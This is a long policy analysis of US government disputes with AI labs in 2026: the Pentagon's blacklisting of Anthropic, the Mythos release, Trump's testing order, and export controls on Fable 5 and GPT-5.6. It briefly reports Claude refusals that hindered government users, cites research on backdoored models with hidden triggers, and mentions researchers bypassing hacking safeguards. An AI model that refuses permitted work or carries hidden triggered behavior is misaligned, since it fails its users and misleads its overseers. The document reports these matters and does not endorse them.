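Lin also found that the designation broke the 2010 law. An open argument about contract terms was not the kind of sabotage Congress had in mind. The only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the decision. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, not by the official negotiating the contract. The record contained no discussion of milder measures.

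Anthropic argued more broadly, relying on the 1952 steel mills case, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin ruled that the company had not shown this, but she stopped agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic admitted that it built restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped government users from doing their work, and that there had been a dispute about using Claude in a military operation abroad. On free speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon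 had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. He also held that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The different laws explain part of the split. One law refers to an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to a merely stubborn supplier, while the other covers "any person", which certainly includes one. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban, which were much broader than a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers. But the two courts also gave incompatible accounts of why the same officials acted against the same company in the same week.

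They also treated the incidents involving Claude differently. The refusals in Lin's record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that his company had no objection. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that Claude would fail in a war, although the 2018 law requires only a risk and courts usually defer to the military about risks.

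On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words suggest that the law was meant for other threats. The full court had not decided by November 20, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in effect until it acts. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, called a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

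### Is a supplier that can change its model a security risk?

Michael first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to models it had delivered. A better version of the argument relies on Claude's training rather than on Anthropic's access. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles that the company chose, and nobody can inspect the trained model and list everything it will refuse to do. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

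The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but testers can miss behavior they don't think to look for. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may not remove the hidden behavior. The Pentagon could refuse updates and keep a version it trusts, but that version would soon be out of date. To keep up with other militaries, the Pentagon would have to keep accepting new models from a company with strong views about how to fight.

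The supplier's motives may not matter much. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. If a model refuses an order during a battle, the commander has the same problem whether the refusal was malicious or principled. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, also answer to voters for how the country fights.

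Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it. But that would not have removed Claude from the products other contractors sell to the military. Lin thought ordinary contracting rules could deal with subcontractors. However, the rule she gave as an example exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, and that exemption might cover some uses of Claude. The Pentagon therefore had a fair reason to want a stronger tool.

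The argument does not easily explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the Pentagon was willing to use OpenAI's models behind filters that OpenAI controlled, which gave OpenAI more power over military users during an operation than Anthropic had. The government said the difference was trust, but its evidence was mostly that Anthropic had argued with it openly, whereas a company planning sabotage would have done better to sign the contract and keep quiet.

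The government's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had used the designation because it had to act quickly. Yet Hegseth gave his department six months to remove Claude. The urgency and the six-month deadline are compatible if the aim was to stop new systems from depending on Claude, but together they don't fit well with a fear of imminent sabotage.

The Pentagon therefore had a good case for replacing Anthropic and a reasonable one for keeping Claude out of its contractors' military work, but a much weaker one for calling the company a threat to national security.

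### What refusing cost

Amodei and Altman faced similar demands in the same week and chose differently, so executives clearly had some freedom. The comparison does not show exactly how much, because their situations differed. Amodei was defending limits that had applied for two years and that he considered part of the reason Anthropic existed. Altman was in a stronger negotiating position because the Pentagon was about to lose a supplier it relied on, and he had just seen what happened to a company that refused.

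The contract was a small part of the revenue Anthropic could lose. Its $200 million ceiling, spread over two years, comes to $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling. Most of the potential loss therefore depended on what other customers might do. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

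Anthropic made these estimates while trying to prove harm, and the worst of the harm it predicted never happened. Lin blocked most of the measures within a month, and government lawyers later cited reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. The dispute also brought the company customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States on the weekend after the deadline. Amodei's freedom to refuse depended partly on Lin acting quickly. A smaller lab, or one whose cloud suppliers had taken Hegseth's ban literally, might have had to give in before a judge ruled.

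Staff had less influence on the main decisions than Google's employees had on Project Maven in 2018. Hundreds of workers at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic, and some filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. This pressure did not stop Altman from signing OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and the company's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over it in March. Criticism from staff and users probably did help produce the tighter surveillance clause, since Altman announced it after a weekend of complaints. Anthropic's chief executive had already taken the position that protesting staff at the other companies wanted.

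The case could still make other executives more cautious. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure whether they are at risk of that label. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court. An executive who reads the ruling the same way may accept the government's next demand without arguing publicly, and outsiders would then have no way to tell that the government had applied pressure.

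The dispute is only weak evidence that governments get more involved as models become more capable. Hegseth wanted the same clause in every AI contract, whatever the model could do, and no new Claude capability set off the confrontation. His department's dependence on Claude seems to have mattered more. That dependence was also hard to end. The Pentagon was still officially treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk in April 2026, when one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, began using Mythos, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

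## Claude Mythos and government testing before release, April to early June 2026

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company's tests showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and work out how to exploit them, mostly without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to offer Mythos to the public.

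Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to organizations that could use it for defense. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Participants could search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

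By then Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Maintainers had already fixed both, so outsiders could check them. The larger total was harder to check in April, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had counted more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June.

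### Who decided to withhold it

Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release mainly because the same ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it until someone notices, unless the company has already found and repaired it. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, so withholding Mythos could at most give defenders a head start. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and eventually release models as capable as Mythos more widely.

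Anthropic's documents name no individual who made the decision. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that "we decided" to release it to a small number of partners. In a footnote, it added that its main rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this, so the decision to withhold Mythos depended on the judgment of Anthropic's leaders. The company's assessment under that policy had found catastrophic risks to be low, though Anthropic had been worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely.

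Government bodies had tested Mythos, and Anthropic had been discussing its hacking abilities with US officials. Neither document suggests that officials proposed the restriction. Anthropic may have found a small release more attractive because it was short of computing power. The White House later questioned whether the company had enough to serve its users.

That question came up when Anthropic wanted to give another 70 organizations access to Mythos. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed the plan on national security grounds and because it doubted Anthropic could serve both its existing users and the government. This was a case of level 3 on the involvement scale. The second reason also suggests officials were protecting the government's own access to the model.

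On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice the number the White House had objected to adding. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government for several weeks beforehand. The objection may have delayed the expansion.

### A hands-off administration changes course

The Trump administration had spent its first year removing rules for AI companies. After revoking Biden's reporting rule, Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. By early May 2026, officials were considering a plan to make the Pentagon test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) linked the change to Mythos and reported that the National Cyber Director's office had met with industry twice the week before about the security risks of advanced models.

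The Mythos case is better evidence than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that government involvement rises with model capability. The executive order that followed in June applies to models with advanced hacking abilities, which Mythos had just demonstrated.

Factors other than capability had an influence too. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that many of Trump's supporters wanted AI regulation. Government testing had also begun before Mythos existed.

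### What CAISI can see

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to government testing in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including in classified facilities. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so testers who saw only the refusal would learn little about what could happen if someone stole the weights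 or got around the safeguards.

Specialists from other agencies can join the tests. But CAISI's announcement mentions only sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements", not any power to stop or delay a release. CAISI's influence therefore depends on whether the lab takes the result seriously and on what other officials do once they hear about it.

### Ninety days become thirty

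The White House wanted a more formal arrangement for the most capable models. On May 19, it showed companies a draft executive order that asked developers to give the government certain models 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 with technology executives present.

Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken since Wednesday night with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI czar. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump said he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

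Semafor reported that the three men had persuaded the White House to delay the order, with help from sympathetic officials in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Musk denied pressing for the delay, according to PYMNTS. The industry was divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order and xAI had accepted CAISI's testing two weeks earlier.

Other objections were more practical. One industry source asked why the Treasury would have a leading role in finding software flaws, a job that usually belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST. There were also questions about whether a lab could still share a model with allied governments during the 90 days.

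Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed an order. The opponents had won a much shorter window of up to 30 days, but the order kept the draft's basic system, including the classified benchmark, the category of "covered frontier models" and the Treasury's role.

### How the order works

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for assessing AI models' hacking abilities. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

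The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads this as letting the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, helps with the design through NIST, but the order does not require the director to consult the department about a model.

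A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model. The order calls for rules to protect the company's secrets during that time. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Suppose a lab wants to give a covered model to some banks and power companies on September 1. The government could have it from August 2, compared with June 3 under the 90-day draft. If the partners then need six weeks to repair their systems, the public gets the model in mid-October. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the total delay could be much longer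 than 30 days.

This arrangement closely resembles Project Glasswing, in which selected defenders also got a model first. The main difference is that Anthropic chose its own partners, while the order gives officials a part in choosing them. Their involvement could help a rural hospital that no AI company would think to invite, or a well-connected company that wants an advantage over its competitors.

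Trump's order states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval of model releases. Biden's order made reporting compulsory and used a public threshold of computing power. Trump's classified test is closer to the danger that worries officials, but developers can't apply it on their own. It also covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous for another reason, such as helping with biological weapons, could fall outside the scheme.

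### A framework the public cannot read

The voluntary framework was due by August 1, and a White House official said it was finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

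Meta's presence at the meeting was new. Hale's (2026) *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* reports that the White House had urged Meta in June to submit its models for review, as its competitors already did. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google among the participants. xAI is not on AI Now's list or the list of companies at the meeting, but both lists are incomplete. Agreeing to a voluntary framework commits a company to less than handing over a particular model would.

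The White House decided not to publish the framework, even though the order classified only the benchmarking process. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

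Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its published reports on models, another source of public information, while agencies carried out the order.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which abilities worried the NSA most. The case is much weaker for the rules on choosing partners and protecting companies' secrets, because companies that have read them can plan launches around them while smaller rivals have to guess. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open-source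 models had largely missed the preview.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise in which federally funded research centers with security clearances would check the government's assessments and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The benchmark could stay classified, and federal agencies would still make the final decision.

### Can it stay voluntary?

Law firms advised their clients on what "voluntary" meant in practice. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) called the order "light-touch". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, and suggested that developers consider whether to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules.

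Ropes & Gray explained how a voluntary practice could become the expected standard without any new law. Once most large companies take part, staying out can look reckless to customers and officials. The firm also warned developers to examine how the government would protect their intellectual property before agreeing to anything.

Just Security gave the best legal reason to take the word "voluntary" seriously. A president can't create a licensing system without authority from Congress, the order claims no such authority, and courts would quickly block an attempt to create one anyway. But this protects a company only from a formal licensing requirement, not from officials using other laws against it if it disappoints them.

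The skeptics soon had better evidence. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and later in June OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the result a de facto involuntary licensing system in which even the administration did not know what a company had to do to qualify. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached almost the same conclusion. It added that a president could secretly favor a political ally when choosing trusted partners, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, feared that officials could make approval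 conditional on changes to the content a model will produce.

Some of the powers these critics describe existed before June 2. Export controls would have been available even if Trump had never signed the order. But the order makes such powers easier to use as leverage, because officials see what a model can do before its release and the company knows they have.

Even a modest threat can be enough to make a lab join the scheme. Suppose joining delays a model by 30 days, and a lab thinks that refusing carries a one-in-five chance of an order that keeps the model off the market for 180 days. The expected delay from refusing is then 36 days, so joining is the better choice even though the order would probably never come. If the lab put the chance at one in ten, the expected delay would be 18 days and it might well refuse. The government's treatment of companies that refuse could therefore make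 the scheme more or less voluntary without any change to its text.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow such restrictions temporarily, with public disclosure and review by the courts. That would give the government a binding power that the June order disclaims, but companies would know the rules and where to challenge a decision.

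## The government holds back two companies' models, June and July 2026

A week after President Trump signed the order that set up voluntary testing, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. From Tuesday, June 9, anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had filters to block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer filters, and only selected members of Project Glasswing could use it. By Friday night Anthropic had switched off both versions everywhere.

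The government had tested Fable before the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours, and that none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that everything the government communicated seemed to encourage the release. Anthropic's cooperation with testers (level 1 on the involvement scale) did not prevent a binding order three days after the launch.

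### From launch to shutdown

The trouble began when officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes this account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen writes in *A Dangerous Turn in AI* that Anthropic does not accept it. The company's statement on the day of the shutdown mentioned no such request. Sacks spoke on the record, but he had left his post and was defending the administration, so the request is plausible but not established.

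At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in any country. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. The company complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

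The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks compared it to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that older and weaker models, including some from competitors, could do everything the Amazon researchers had shown. It added that the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI considered both the original and the later safeguards "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, though the company had good reason not to misquote an agency whose department had just shut down its best product. If the account is right, the order looks excessive on technical grounds, although an official could accept that the safeguards were strong and still think the remaining risk too high.

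### Amazon's part

Anthropic has confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers. How the report reached the government is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House. In July, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler about this. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, and he declined to confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's opinion.

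Amazon's motive is also unclear. It is a major investor in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells its models to cloud customers, so a ban was likely to cost Amazon money. This makes it less likely that Amazon was trying to hurt a competitor. It may have thought the problem was serious, or wanted officials to hear about it from Amazon first.

### How a letter can remove a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of products and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also privately send one company what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, saying that a certain kind of export now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately and without public comment. Kessler told Congress that it doesn't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy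 departments, which review ordinary license applications.

Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that could end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A model that is very good at hacking would interest those services, but the regulation applies to specific countries, and Lutnick's order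 also covered ordinary civilians in countries such as Norway.

The order also applied to people inside the United States because of a rule about "deemed exports". Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer who is in San Francisco on a work visa counts as exporting it to Canada. The rule no longer applies to her if she becomes a permanent resident.

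This is why Americans also lost access to the models under a rule about foreigners. Anthropic could perhaps have blocked connections from abroad, but it had no reliable way to check the nationality of people in the United States. Many people also used Fable through another company's software. When an American bank connects its programming tools to Fable, for example, Anthropic sees requests from the bank and cannot tell whether the programmer is a citizen. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export.

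*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the possibility that a complete shutdown also served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order more visible. But Anthropic's explanation is convincing without a political motive, because willfully breaking export-control law can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could not have checked their nationalities in one evening.

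### Is using a model an export?

Fable's weights never left Anthropic's servers. Users sent questions over the internet and received answers. The order was lawful only if something in that exchange counts as an export, and lawyers have considered three possibilities.

| What might count as the export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive them |
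| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Foreign users who get such answers | Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not list any dangerous outputs |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user and employee | Commerce had long treated remote use of software as outside its export rules |

Lutnick's order depended on the last of these. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked that power.

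The government's best argument is that access to a model can let a rival slowly acquire the technology through distillation. The rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of copying its models this way, so it would be awkward for the company to deny the danger.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code, which is very hard to turn back into the original. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code an export, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make answering a question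 an export.

That comparison seems persuasive for ordinary use, though a court might treat a customer who sends millions of suspicious questions differently. The government's case is stronger for Anthropic's foreign researchers who handle the weights. But Rozenshtein notes that barring them from the model could have kept some of the people best able to fix the problem from working on it.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. According to The Next Web (2026), it also signaled that it would ask the judge to block enforcement while the case was pending. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never rule on whether using a model is an export. Without a ruling, officials can still threaten other labs with the same theory.

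### How the models came back

Anthropic negotiated this time, whereas in March it had sued the Pentagon within a week of the formal supply-chain designations. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, and that Amodei kept a low profile, which helped reduce friction. These details come from unnamed people who knew about the talks, but they fit the quick improvement in relations.

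On Friday, June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners. Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Lutnick approved whole organizations, so nobody had to sort individual users by nationality, which was the problem that had caused the shutdown.

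The more powerful version came back first because officials could choose who used it. Fable 5 stayed offline for four more days. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, almost three weeks after it went offline.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions Lutnick attached in a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

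Anthropic described its promises in more detail:

- Government testers will get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that come with them. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the testers.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse, and will show them its threat reports before publication.
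- It will create teams for joint research and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years, so the order does not explain all of this. The promise of computing power and dedicated staff goes further than a contract to test models, and because the wording includes "future models", a dispute about one product could lead to a lasting arrangement.

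Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. It matches what Sacks said the government had wanted from the start.

None of the published conditions limits use by foreigners. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to prevent foreign access. The simplest explanation is that officials wanted to block the model until Anthropic changed the safeguards, and used a law about foreigners because no law let them block it directly.

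### OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in stages

OpenAI was preparing its own model, GPT-5.6, while Fable was offline. On June 24, Altman told his staff that the company would first release it to a small group of partners because the government had asked. In a memo the next day, which The Information obtained, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

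Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* attributed the request to two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that handles science and technology policy. Altman also spoke with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. An unnamed source named the offices and described Lutnick's concern. OpenAI confirmed the request when it opened the preview on June 26.

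OpenAI's public description was milder than Altman's memo. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it submitted names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default", but accepted it as the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. Altman wrote on X that the process wasn't quite what OpenAI considered optimal.

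OpenAI's own rules did not require the restriction. In the company's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the most capable version of GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework.

On July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light" after CAISI's tests and more meetings. A White House official denied this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

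The denial is accurate about the law, since Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing and nobody has produced a document that required OpenAI to wait. But its account of what happened is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. Both sides had reasons to choose their words carefully. An official who admitted giving approval would have admitted running a licensing system that Congress never authorized. Altman was explaining an unpopular delay to his staff, and it helped him to stress how little choice the company had.

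### Who decided?

Officials proposed withdrawing Anthropic's models, whether or not they asked the company to do so voluntarily before sending the letter. Anthropic would otherwise have kept Fable on the market, probably with a better filter soon, since it was already working to improve its safeguards. Refusing to comply with the letter would have exposed its executives to prosecution, weeks after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. This was a forced decision at level 4 of the involvement scale.

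If Sacks is right about the request, Anthropic had a real choice earlier. Refusing may have seemed reasonable to Anthropic, which thought the problem was minor and knew that the June order had called government testing voluntary. The company also had little reason to expect Commerce to use export law in a way it never had before.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with more information. Officials proposed the limited preview, and OpenAI said it would have preferred another kind of release. The request may have delayed GPT-5.6 by less than the 13 days between the preview and the public release, because OpenAI's testers still had two weeks of work to do before the general launch. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation.

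Refusing would still have been very risky. When Altman told his staff about the plan, Fable had been offline for 12 days and nobody outside the talks knew when it would return. OpenAI accepted a short delay with a likely end date instead of risking a ban with no end date. The government had made a request, which is level 3, but its level 4 order against a competitor made that request much harder to refuse. Unlike the invented lab Larkspur, which had to guess the consequences of refusing, OpenAI had just seen them at Anthropic.

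Kessler later said so fairly openly. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the path in Trump's order. His answer is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement that releases were entirely up to the companies.

Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon led many people to think the government had singled the company out. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein relayed reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Ball argued that Anthropic should have been more careful because the administration saw it as a political enemy.

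The GPT-5.6 case weakens that explanation. Within two weeks, officials had also held back this model from OpenAI, a company on much better terms with them, and Axios' source said they did so because it had "Mythos-like" abilities. Together, the two cases are some of the best evidence that government involvement rises with capability, since officials targeted the two companies whose newest models were unusually good at hacking and left older models alone. Politics or timing may still explain why one company received a phone call and the other a letter. OpenAI had not yet released its model, so it could delay the release without taking anything away from the public.

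### A show of strength or a quick retreat?

One reading is that the state can now stop a frontier model within hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* considers it settled that the government, not the companies, will determine whether a model is too dangerous. The June letter supports this. Lutnick didn't need a new law, a court or the agreement of other departments, and a company worth more than $900 billion obeyed the same evening.

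But this power depends on who holds the model. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on servers the company controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, people would have downloaded them within minutes, and the government could not have recalled the copies. An order like Lutnick's therefore works best against American companies that keep their models closed.

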